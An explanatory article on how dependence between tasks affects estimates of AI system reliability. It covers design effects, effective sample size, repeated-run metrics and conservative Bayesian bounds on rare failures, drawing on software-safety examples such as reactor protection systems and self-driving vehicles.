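# Are Tasks Independent Draws? How Dependence Between Tasks Changes Estimates of Deployed AI Reliability

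## What it means to treat tasks as independent draws

Software reliability is the probability that a program does what its users need, without failure, under stated conditions of use. For AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents, people usually estimate it by giving the system a set of tasks and reporting the share it completes successfully. Developers publish these figures with new models, and companies compute them from their own product logs. The calculations usually treat tasks as independent draws from one unchanging pool, like balls drawn from an urn and put back. Real tasks are dependent because they come in conversations, from people with habits, and through services whose performance varies from day to day. This dependence can leave one estimate unaffected and make another badly wrong, so how much it matters depends on what is being estimated.

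### Tasks and the usage distribution

A task is one request or job whose outcome someone can score, usually as success or failure. Where a task begins and ends is partly a matter of choice. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that a single prompt and its response may count as one task for a narrow service, while a billing dispute may take several turns to resolve. Defining tasks more broadly puts related prompts inside a single task, so their influence on each other no longer counts as dependence between tasks, but it also leaves fewer tasks to count.

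The usage distribution is the set of frequencies with which different tasks occur in real use. Together with the system's chance of success on each task, it fixes the average success rate p:

p = Σ P(x) · s(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of task x in use, s(x) is the probability that the system succeeds on it, and the sum runs over all possible tasks. For a conventional program that always starts from the same state, s(x) is either 0 or 1 because a given input always works or always fails, and the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so s(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

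Two people can therefore use the same model and get different success rates. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user with 90% of tasks like the first set and 10% like the second would see about 87% success, while a user with the reverse mix would see about 59%.

### One fixed distribution, and independence given it

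Statisticians call outcomes independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when two conditions hold, either of which can fail without the other. First, every task comes from the same fixed distribution, so neither the mix of tasks nor the system's chance of success on each one changes. Second, outcomes are independent given that distribution, so someone who already knows it learns nothing about one task's outcome from seeing another's.

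Neither claim requires the tasks to be equally hard. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. The choice of question then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a score, and the randomness of the answer contributes 1/6. The total is 1/4, the same as for a fair coin toss. As long as the questions are drawn at random from the pool, their scores are i.i.d., just like a series of coin tosses, even if some questions are easy and others hard.

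The words "given that distribution" matter, as a coin of unknown bias shows. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50%, but a first head makes it likely that the coin is the 90% one, which raises the chance of a second head to 82%. The tosses are therefore independent only for someone who knows which coin was picked. For anyone else they are still exchangeable, which means that the joint probability of the outcomes does not depend on their order: heads then tails has a probability of 9%, and so does tails then heads. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti generalises the example. Any infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures has the same probabilities as a two-step procedure in which chance first picks a hidden success rate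 and then generates independent outcomes at that rate.

This dependence makes testing possible, since early outcomes are informative about later ones only because they share an unknown rate. It becomes a problem when the test involves one coin but real use involves many. A thousand tosses of the 90% coin would measure that coin's bias to within about two percentage points, but wouldn't reveal that the average across the drawer is 50%. Similarly, a company that runs its entire test on one good afternoon has measured only how reliable the system was that afternoon.

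### What people estimate from a record of outcomes

A system that succeeds on 950 of 1,000 tasks has a mean success rate of 95%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe the mean success rate as the dominant measure for AI agents. They object that it cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

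The error bar around the average is a different quantity. Under the i.i.d. assumption its basis is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

With p = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the result is 95% plus or minus about 1.4 points. The n in the formula is the number of independent tasks, so this interval is too narrow if the 1,000 tasks provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

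Some failures, such as deleting a customer's database, are so serious that an operator hopes to see none in a test. The operator then wants an upper bound on how often such a failure might still occur. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the standard figures for safety systems: about 3,000 demands without a failure support 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 will fail. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the demands are independent.

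The remaining quantity is the chance of many failures close together, which often determines whether a person or a business finds a system acceptable. At a 95% success rate, someone who hands over 20 independent tasks in a day has about a 1 in 390 chance of seeing five or more fail. A related quantity is the probability that the next n tasks all succeed, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses as its definition of reliability. If tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is p to the power n, or about 36% for 20 tasks at 95%.

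### How real tasks depart from the assumption

A session effect is dependence between tasks in one session, caused by a shared context, memory, user or server. For example, an assistant reading a budget mistakes euros for dollars, and its next four answers in the conversation contain the same mistake. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) treats independence as reasonable when each task runs in a fresh session and doubtful when context builds up. Session effects can make both the error bar and the estimated chance of several failures close together wrong. They also weaken a bound on rare failures if the failure-free tasks came from only a few sessions. They can shift the average too, if the test used fresh sessions but real conversations are long enough for the system to do worse late in them.

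A latent performance state is an unrecorded condition of the service that changes the failure rate of many tasks while it lasts. For example, a fault in one pool of servers can garble the answers to unrelated questions from many users. Engineers knew this pattern long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, observe that a failure makes it more likely that the computer is overloaded, and therefore that a second failure will follow. Ignoring latent states most distorts estimates of the chance of many failures close together. It also makes bounds on rare failures unreliable, because a long clean record may come entirely from periods when the failure rate was low, and it makes the error bar around the average too narrow.

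Drift is change over time in who uses the system, what they ask, or how well it does on a given kind of task. A tax assistant that passed its tests in October will have different users in the week before the filing deadline. In the formula for p, drift alters P(x) or s(x), so it can change the average and everything computed from it. Even a small change can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of future inputs to be identical to the recorded one, and they give the example of software with a maintenance mode that one particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the two distributions otherwise match.

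Correlation and drift do different kinds of harm. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are related. Correlation alone therefore leaves the average unbiased, provided that the sampling was proper, meaning that every task in the population and period of interest had the same chance of entering the sample. Variances do not add up so simply, because each pair of related tasks contributes a covariance. Suppose the 1,000 tasks came from 100 users with ten tasks each, and in the extreme case each user's ten tasks either all succeeded or all failed. The estimate would still be 95% and still be unbiased, but it would rest on 100 independent observations, and the margin would be about 4.3 points instead of 1.4. (Survey statisticians call the resulting tenfold increase in variance a design effect of ten.)

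Drift changes the quantity the tester is trying to estimate. The October figure for the tax assistant may be a good estimate of the October success rate, with a correct error bar, and still be wrong about April. More test tasks from October would only narrow the interval around the October rate. Whether a fault counts as drift or a latent state depends partly on the time scale. A fault that comes and goes many times within the period of interest averages out in a long enough sample, whereas one that arrives after the test and stays changes the success rate p.

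### Where the assumption came from, and the best case for it

The assumption is much older than language models. Reliability engineers call the usage distribution the operational profile, a concept that John Musa and his co-workers developed in the 1980s so that tests would reflect how customers used a system. If testers draw their cases from the operational profile, the share of failures in the test estimates the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn demand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, trace the i.i.d. model back to early work on random testing and note that regulators have recommended it where appropriate. They also stress that nobody can be completely certain the model holds in practice.

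Sampling from a profile requires a population, which Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, identify as all possible scenarios of use, weighted by how often they occur. Miller applies a similar idea to language models, treating the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, which gives the standard error a population to refer to. An operational profile describes what users do, and an engineer can check it against logs. The super-population behind a benchmark consists of whatever other questions its makers might have collected, and nothing guarantees that users ask them in those proportions. An error bar on a benchmark score can therefore be correct for those questions but irrelevant to a deployed product. Miller also notes that benchmarks often draw questions in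 related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, and recommends clustered standard errors for them.

Independence is most plausible for systems that act rarely and start afresh each time. The usual example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, which has to act only when the plant leaves its safe range. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such demands are far enough apart to be approximately independent. Ladkin and Littlewood add the condition that the software must return to its initial state after each demand. They write that many protection systems meet this condition, but ordinary software can fail to meet it in ways that are hard to spot. Their example is the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Restarting it does not completely reset the computer, because it leaves part of the memory uncleared so that its random-number generator can use the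 leftover contents as a seed.

For language models, the counterpart of the reset is a new chat. The 2025 paper by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues bases its i.i.d. assumption on new chats, because most chatbots let users start a conversation without any history and benchmarks normally run every task that way. The paper excludes long-context use and agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools. Within those limits, its argument about conversation history is sound. But demands on a reactor protection system are rare enough that, besides the system's memory being cleared, its surroundings have time to change between one demand and the next.

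A popular AI service is closer to another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a telephone switch that handles calls continuously. Calls alter the state of the switch, an event in one town brings a burst of calls to that town, and one call prompts another. Testers can still treat two calls as nearly independent if they are far apart in time. Opening a new chat doesn't separate tasks in this way. The same user comes back with the same kind of problem, and as Zhao points out, separate requests can still share stored documents, caches and the route to a server. Two strangers who open new chats in the same minute can both fail because one machine is overloaded.

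## How correlated outcomes change averages, error bars and bad days

Two failures caused by the same overloaded machine give little more information about a system's reliability than one failure does. Statisticians describe this loss of information with three related quantities. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same cluster, which is any group of tasks that share something, such as a user, session or server. The design effect is the true variance of an average divided by the variance it would have if the tasks were independent. The effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by the design effect, which equals the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision.

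### The design effect

Suppose that every task succeeds with probability p, that tasks come in clusters of m, that any two outcomes in a cluster have correlation ρ, and that different clusters are independent. An outcome that counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure has variance p(1−p). The number of successes in a cluster has a variance equal to the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρp(1−p) for each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs:

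variance of successes in one cluster = m·p(1−p) + m(m−1)·ρ·p(1−p) = m·p(1−p)·[1 + (m−1)ρ]

The variances of independent clusters add up, so for n tasks in total:

variance of the average = p(1−p)/n · [1 + (m−1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for household surveys in 1965. It equals 1 when ρ = 0 and m when ρ = 1, as with the 100 users whose ten tasks all succeeded or all failed. Real pairs won't all have the same correlation, but Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

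Suppose a log contains 10,000 tasks, 20 from each of 500 users, with a 95% success rate and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between outcomes for the same user. If one task fails, the chance that another task from the same user fails rises from 5% to 14.5%. Differences between users can produce this correlation. If each user has a fixed success rate, ρ is the variance of those rates divided by p(1−p), where p is the overall success rate, so here the rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 10,000 tasks give an estimate about as precise as 3,450 independent ones would. Treating the tasks as independent would give a standard error of 0.22 points instead of 0.37, and a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.43 points instead of 0.73.

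Some test sets are far more repetitive than this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Its ρ is about 0.9, which widens a 1.2-point margin of error to 7.5 points.

The formula also shows that adding users raises the effective sample size more than collecting extra tasks from the same users. Collecting 40 tasks instead of 20 from each of the 500 users would raise it from 3,450 to about 4,080. Collecting the same 10,000 extra tasks from 500 new users would raise it to about 6,900.

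### The floor under a shared state

A single cluster of n tasks counts for n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. The denominator equals nρ + (1−ρ), which is larger than nρ whenever ρ is below 1, so the cluster counts for less than 1/ρ independent tasks. Bay and Yearick call this limit the correlation ceiling and note that a cluster reaches half of it after about 1/ρ tasks. At ρ = 0.1, one user's tasks never count for more than ten independent ones, and 500 users' tasks never count for more than 5,000, however many the company logs.

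Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, a paper from the online marketplace eBay, write the variance of one user's average in a form that makes the floor visible:

variance of one user's average = σ²·[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

Here σ² is the variance of a single observation. More observations shrink the first term towards zero but don't change the second. The number of observations needed rises steeply as the total variance approaches that second term. According to a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), matching the precision of n₀ independent observations takes n₀(1−ρ)/(1−n₀ρ) observations from one cluster. With ρ = 0.01, an effective sample of 50 takes 99 observations and an effective sample of 90 takes 891, while no number of observations gives an effective sample of 100.

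This is tolerable when the clusters are users, since a popular product has many of them. It's much worse when a condition of the service affects all traffic at once, because the whole day's log is then a single cluster. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day at 95% success, and two tasks on the same day have a correlation of only 0.001. The day's log then gives as much information about the long-run success rate as just under 1,000 independent tasks. The day's average has a standard error of 0.69 points as an estimate of that rate, while the usual formula gives 0.02. Increasing the volume to ten million tasks a day would leave the standard error at 0.69. Averaging over thirty days would reduce it to about 0.13, provided that the condition on one day is unrelated to the condition on the next. If faults typically last a week, each week is a single cluster.

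The floor applies only to the long-run rate. If the question is how often the service failed yesterday, yesterday's tasks can be treated as independent given that day's conditions, and a million of them answer it almost exactly. Similarly, in logs of mathematics problems that Bay and Yearick analyse, 10,000 attempts at one problem measure the success rate on that problem very precisely, but they estimate the benchmark average only about as well as two independent observations would.

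### Outcomes in sequence

In a cluster model, all tasks in a group are equally related. In a long session or a stream of requests, neighbouring tasks are usually more alike than distant ones. The simplest model of this is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of success depends only on whether the previous task succeeded. If neighbouring outcomes have correlation r, outcomes k tasks apart have correlation r^k.

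For a long sequence, the design effect is one plus twice the sum of the correlations at every distance, a standard result that *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) states for Markov chains in general. With correlations of r^k the sum is a geometric series:

1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = 1 + 2r/(1−r) = (1+r)/(1−r)

At r = 0.5 the variance triples, and at r = 0.9 it is 19 times as large. With 95% success and r = 0.5, a failure follows a failure 52.5% of the time and follows a success 2.5% of the time, so runs of failures average about two. Ten thousand such tasks give as precise an average as about 3,330 independent tasks, close to the figure for the 500 users. But the variance has no floor here. The correlation with earlier outcomes fades, so doubling the number of tasks also doubles the equivalent number of independent tasks.

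The formula (1+r)/(1−r) is easy to misuse, because people can measure r from neighbouring tasks and stop there. Suppose a hidden condition of the service drives the failures. Neighbouring outcomes might have a correlation of only 0.01, since most tasks succeed whatever the condition, but the condition might last so long that the correlation shrinks by just 0.1% with each further task. The formula then gives a design effect of 1.02, while summing the actual correlations gives 21. Even a more careful calculation can miss most of the effect. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, sums correlations only between outcomes up to 100 steps apart, because estimates at longer distances are noisy. That is sensible for the computer simulations it discusses, but it would give 2.9 for this service.

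### Heavy users, light users and two different averages

In real logs, the number of tasks varies from person to person. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) give the same design effect for grouped data in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, a guide from Microsoft, but warn that the formula's assumptions are unrealistic because groups differ in both size and average.

Differences in size have a known correction. Large clusters contain more pairs, so they contribute more to the variance. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses the classical replacement for m:

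m̄(1 + CV²)

Here m̄ is the average cluster size, and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. The result is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen task comes from. Suppose the 10,000 tasks come from 50 heavy users with 110 tasks each and 450 light users with 10 each. The average is still 20 tasks per user, but a randomly chosen task comes, on average, from a user with 65. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 7.4 instead of 2.9, which leaves about 1,350 effective tasks and a standard error of 0.59 points. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the plain average size as a reasonable approximation. That is true when cluster sizes are similar, but here it would understate the variance by a factor of two and a half.

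The correction assumes that the number of tasks a user has is unrelated to how well those tasks go. The two are often related, because people who succeed with a tool use it more and also learn how to ask. Suppose the heavy users succeed on 99% of their tasks and the light users on 90%. Then about 95% of all tasks succeed, but the average user's success rate is about 91%. A company can use the average over tasks to estimate how many failures it will have to deal with, and the average over users to estimate what a typical customer experiences.

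Medical statisticians call this informative cluster size. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate it with an invented trial where a treatment has an effect of 5 in three groups of 10 participants and an effect of 1 in three groups of 100. The average effect is 1.4 across participants and 3 across groups.

Which version of a product looks better can depend on which of the two averages is used. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the first version succeeds in 200 of 300 tries with one user and 10 of 30 with another, while the second succeeds in 20 of 24 and 100 of 200. The second version has a lower success rate per try (54% against 64%) but a higher average per user (67% against 50%).

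Some obvious ways to remove dependence also change which average is being estimated. If an analyst keeps one random task from each of the 500 users, the remaining outcomes are independent, but they estimate the average over users, 91%, rather than the average over tasks. Nie and colleagues propose weighting each user by n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), which gives the most precise estimate possible when all users have the same underlying average. For the heavy and light users above, this weighting gives 91.5%, which is neither the average over tasks nor the average over users. Kahan and colleagues warn of the same bias in two common methods for grouped data, mixed-effects models and generalised estimating equations with an exchangeable correlation, and add that larger samples don't remove it.

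### Bad days

Correlation distorts estimates of how often failures pile up more than it distorts error bars. If tasks are independent, the person with 20 tasks at 95% success has a 1 in 390 chance of five or more failures. If success rates instead differ between users but still average 95%, the chance rises to about 1 in 20, assuming the rates follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1) with ρ = 0.1. Among 500 users, about 25 would then have five or more failures, compared with one or two under independence. The share of users who see no failures also rises, from 36% to 58%.

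A state that affects the whole service produces the same pattern across days. Suppose a service handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails on 0.526% of them on 19 days in 20, and on 10% of them on the other day. Its average failure rate is 0.95 × 0.526% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1%. If tasks failed independently at 1%, the daily count would average 10 with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance of 50 or more failures in a day would be around 1 in 10^19. But the expected count on a bad day is 100, so nearly every bad day has more than 50 failures. Days with 50 or more failures therefore make up about 5% of all days, or about 18 a year.

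The intraclass correlation here is only 0.043, but with 1,000 tasks in each day's cluster, the design effect is 44. Each day's tasks therefore give about as much information about the average failure rate as 23 independent tasks. If bad days fall at random, an operator who watches the service for 30 days has a 21% chance of seeing none. That operator would then report a failure rate of about half a percent with a narrow error bar.

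The effective sample size corrects the variance, but it can't correct this calculation, because the chance of many failures on the same day depends on the whole distribution of failure rates. Suppose a second service has the same 1% average and the same ρ of 0.043, but its daily failure rate follows a beta distribution instead of jumping between two values. It also has 50 or more failures on about 5% of days, but it reaches 150 about once a year, which the two-rate service practically never does. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, for safety tests, putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only a rough approximation, and that modelling the varying failure rate directly is sounder.

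The effective sample size of a dataset can depend on what is being estimated. In a collection of documents that Noonan examined, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for setting a cutoff at the median score, and about 621 for setting one at the 95th percentile.

### Repeating one task

In the cases so far, assuming independence has mostly made systems look more predictable than they are. When the same task is run repeatedly, the assumption can also make systems look worse than they are. The usual measure for repeated runs is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed.

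Suppose half of all tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. If one randomly chosen task is run five times, the chance that all five runs succeed is 100% if it comes from the first half and 0.6^5, or about 8%, if it comes from the second. The average of the two is 54%. Treating the five runs as independent draws at 80% would give 0.8^5, or 33%.

The true figure can never be lower than the naive one. Let p now be the success probability of a randomly chosen task, with average μ = E[p]. For k of 2 or more, the curve x^k bends upwards between 0 and 1, so it never falls below its tangent at μ:

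p^k ≥ μ^k + k·μ^(k−1)·(p − μ)

Taking the average of both sides removes the last term, because p − μ averages zero:

E[p^k] ≥ μ^k = (E[p])^k

The two sides are equal only if every task has the same success probability, p. For two runs, the gap equals the variance of p, which is 0.04 in the example (68% minus 64%).

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. Single runs passed 19.3% of the time, and 13.8% of the tasks passed all five times. If every run had an independent 19.3% chance of passing, only 0.03% of tasks would be expected to pass all five times. To avoid underestimating repeated success in this way, an analyst has to work task by task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the standard estimator, which calculates, for each task, the share of all possible sets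 of k runs that contain only successes, and then averages those shares over tasks.

The result depends on repeating one task. A person who hands over five unrelated tasks, drawn at random from the pool, has a 33% chance that all five succeed. The result also depends on the runs being independent once the task is fixed, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists among the assumptions behind pass^k. If the runs also share a server that is sometimes faulty, the same inequality applies again, and the chance that all five succeed is higher than the task-by-task calculation gives.

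Assuming independence makes an agent look less consistent than it is on familiar tasks, but it makes retries look more useful than they are on the rest. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) compares a pool in which every task succeeds half the time with one in which half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. With up to two attempts, the uniform pool completes 75% of tasks and the mixed pool 59%. In the mixed pool, 90% of the tasks that fail the first attempt are hard ones, so second attempts usually fail too. Huang also replayed recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0%, where independence would predict 97%, and the cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32.

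### Negative dependence and error bars that are too wide

Correlation can also be negative, typically because the sample was designed to be balanced, and then the usual error bar is too wide. In the same pool, for example, half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 60% of the time. A tester who draws 1,000 tasks at random will usually get slightly more of one kind than the other, which adds uncertainty that taking exactly 500 of each would remove.

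The balanced sample can be grouped into pairs, with one task of each kind in random order. Both tasks in a pair succeed with probability 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, which is less than the 0.64 expected under independence. The correlation is therefore −0.25, and the design effect is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The 1,000 tasks give as much precision as 1,333 independent tasks, and the standard error is 1.10 points instead of 1.26. The average is right only if the two kinds are equally common in real use. Otherwise the tester has to weight them by their real frequencies.

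Comparing two systems on the same tasks brings a similar gain, because a hard task lowers both scores and its effect largely cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts from four models. For comparing groups of prompts, the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study did not apply this correction, called the design effect, when comparing models. Every model had answered every prompt, so the correction would have widened error bars that the shared prompts should narrow.

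In both cases the analyst knows about the negative dependence from how the sample was built. A negative correlation that is only observed in a log deserves more suspicion. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) estimates effective sample sizes for successive time windows of a network service. It counts positive correlations between windows but sets negative ones to zero, because negative correlations in short sequences are often just noise.

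## Claims about rare failures from long runs without failure

When a test ends without a failure, the standard error formula √(p(1−p)/n) gives zero, even though the test hasn't proved the system perfect. The tester needs an upper bound on the failure rate instead, and dependence between tasks can distort that bound much more than it distorts the error bar around an average.

### The rule of three

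If a system fails on each task with probability x and tasks are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1−x)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1−x)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1−x) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small x, ln(1−x) is almost exactly −x, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, it gives the 3,000 failure-free demands that Ladkin and Littlewood cite. For 99% confidence, the logarithm is −4.6 instead of −3.0, so the bound is about 4.6/n. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 46,000 independent demands without a failure.

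Having 99% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 1% chance of passing the test. This is different from a 99% probability that the system meets the target.

The rule also shows that a small safety benchmark can establish little about rare harms. Kaur calculates that requiring 299 independent prompts without a harmful answer is enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. But a perfect score on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, hardly helps to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because it is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

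### When failures come in bursts

Salako and Zhao replace independence with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It is a two-state Markov chain with two parameters: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. These fix the chance q that a failure follows a success, because the share of failing tasks has to stay at x from one task to the next:

x = x·λ + (1−x)·q, so q = (1−λ)x/(1−x)

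A run of n successes needs a success on the first task and then n−1 successes that each follow a success:

chance of n successes = (1−x) · [1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]^(n−1)

If λ = x, a failure is no more likely after a failure than at any other time, and the formula reduces to (1−x)^n. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster, and so do successes. If λ = 1, every outcome matches the first, so the chance of n successes is 1−x for every n.

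For small x the chance of a clean run is roughly e^(−n·x·(1−λ)), so the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 3/(n(1−λ)). The average burst contains 1/(1−λ) failures. With λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten, bursts are ten times rarer than failures, and the 46,000 demands become 460,000. (The design effect for an average would be about 19 here, so dividing n by it would overcorrect.)

An operator who knew λ could use the longer test. But a record with no failures gives no direct evidence of how often one failure follows another, so beliefs about λ have to come from another source.

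### An assessor with slight doubts

Bayesian inference includes those beliefs in the calculation. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as test results arrive. The assessor's confidence is the updated probability that the failure rate is at or below the target. But few people can justify every detail of a prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give.

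Salako and Zhao apply this to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the safety protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. That target was for the hardwired backup. The software-based primary system had a target of one in 1,000, so the example uses a stricter target than the actual software had to meet.

Their assessor is 90% sure that the tests are independent, and gives 5% each to positive dependence (λ above x) and negative dependence (λ below x). The assessor doesn't say how strong the dependence might be, or which failure rates it would go with. For the failure rate itself, Salako and Zhao try three beta distributions. All three average one in 10,000, but they give different probabilities that the system meets the target. Applying their theorem to clean test records of different lengths gives these lowest possible confidences:

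| Prior for the failure rate | Before testing | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20000) | 59% | 72% | 36% | under 1% |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 63% | 79% | 65% | 17% |
| Beta(0.1, 1000) | 83% | 92% | 93% | 91% |

An assessor who assumed independence would have 80%, 86% and 98% confidence after 10,000 tests, and more than 99.9% in all three cases after 100,000. The conservative confidence figure rises at first, then falls towards zero. With the middle prior, it peaks at about 83% after about 22,000 tests.

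The fall comes from the 5% allowance for positive dependence. As clean tests accumulate, the worst case places that 5% on systems that are just worse than the target and have λ = 1. Such a system has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing every test, however many there are. A good system with independent failures becomes less likely to pass them all as the number of tests grows. If it fails on average once in 100,000 demands, it has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, a 37% chance of passing 100,000, and less than a 0.01% chance of passing a million. A long enough clean record is therefore better evidence for perfect correlation than for independent failures at a low but non-zero rate.

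The 5% for negative dependence makes no noticeable difference, because a long run of successes would be even less likely if failures and successes tended to alternate.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

λ = 1 literally describes a system that either fails on every demand or succeeds on every one, which few engineers would believe of a real protection system. Salako and Zhao use it to represent other reasons why a record without failures might mislead, such as test cases that are too easy to be representative or a checking program that misses failures. In both cases, running more of the same tests would produce more successes without providing any more information about the system's reliability.

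A latent performance state can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a service never fails in normal conditions, but on one day in 100, at random, a fault makes it fail on 5% of tasks. Its average failure rate is one in 2,000. A team that runs 50,000 tests in one week has a 93% chance of missing the fault, and if it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 17,000. The independent units are days, so the team needs about 300 days without a fault for 95% confidence that such days are rarer than one in 100.

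How far confidence falls also depends on the prior. In the third row of the table, confidence is still 91% after a million tests, because that prior gives a 50% chance that the failure rate is below about one in 1.7 million. Systems that good would often pass a million tests, so a very low failure rate remains a plausible explanation for the results, alongside perfect correlation.

Believing that the software may have no faults at all goes one step further. Salako and Zhao report that in preliminary work this belief brought the conservative and independent results much closer together. A companion paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, works it out for an assessor who is 70% confident that a simple protection system is fault-free. With θ for that confidence, φ for the probability of positive dependence and b for the target,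 confidence no longer collapses. It rises towards

θ / (θ + (1−b)φ)

which is about 93% for θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.05. A fault-free system passes every test, so a longer record never counts against it. But a perfectly correlated system passes nearly as reliably, so the assessor needs evidence other than more clean tests to remove the last 7% of doubt.

The companion paper also measures how sensitive the upper bound is to the assessor's assumptions. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who assumes independence gets a 99% bound of 3.7 in 100,000 if the software might be fault-free, and 4.7 in 100,000 if its failure rate is at best one in 100,000. In the second case, a 0.35% prior probability of positive dependence raises the bound to about one in ten. A system with independent failures at a rate of one in 100,000 had only a 37% chance of passing all the tests, while a perfectly correlated one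 was almost certain to pass. The clean record therefore raises the 0.35% to more than 1%, and a 99% bound can exclude only 1% of the probability.

The bounds are therefore much more useful as a sensitivity check than as estimates of reliability. If a small allowance for dependence changes the conclusion, the failure-free record alone can't support the claim, and the assessor has to show why the dependence is implausible. Some more recent work omits this check. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future, but it again models failures as a Bernoulli process, with independent trials and one failure rate.

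### Vehicles and other systems that do fail

Self-driving vehicles operate continuously, and nobody expects their software to be fault-free. The companion paper treats each mile as one task and sets a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. If miles are independent, the rule of three gives 300 million miles without a fatal event as the distance needed for 95% confidence. If the assessor allows for positive dependence, additional miles without a fatal event eventually reduce confidence in the target, as happened with failure-free operation in the reactor example.

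A few failures can reverse this. Under perfect correlation every mile would have the same outcome, so a record with both failures and successes rules out λ = 1. As further miles pass without a fatal event, a low failure rate becomes the best explanation, and even the conservative (lowest possible) confidence eventually approaches certainty. Each additional failure greatly increases the distance needed, and failures on consecutive miles increase it further. But if the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor initially believes in positive dependence at least as strongly as in the vehicle meeting its engineering goal, the conservative confidence stays at zero however far the vehicles drive.

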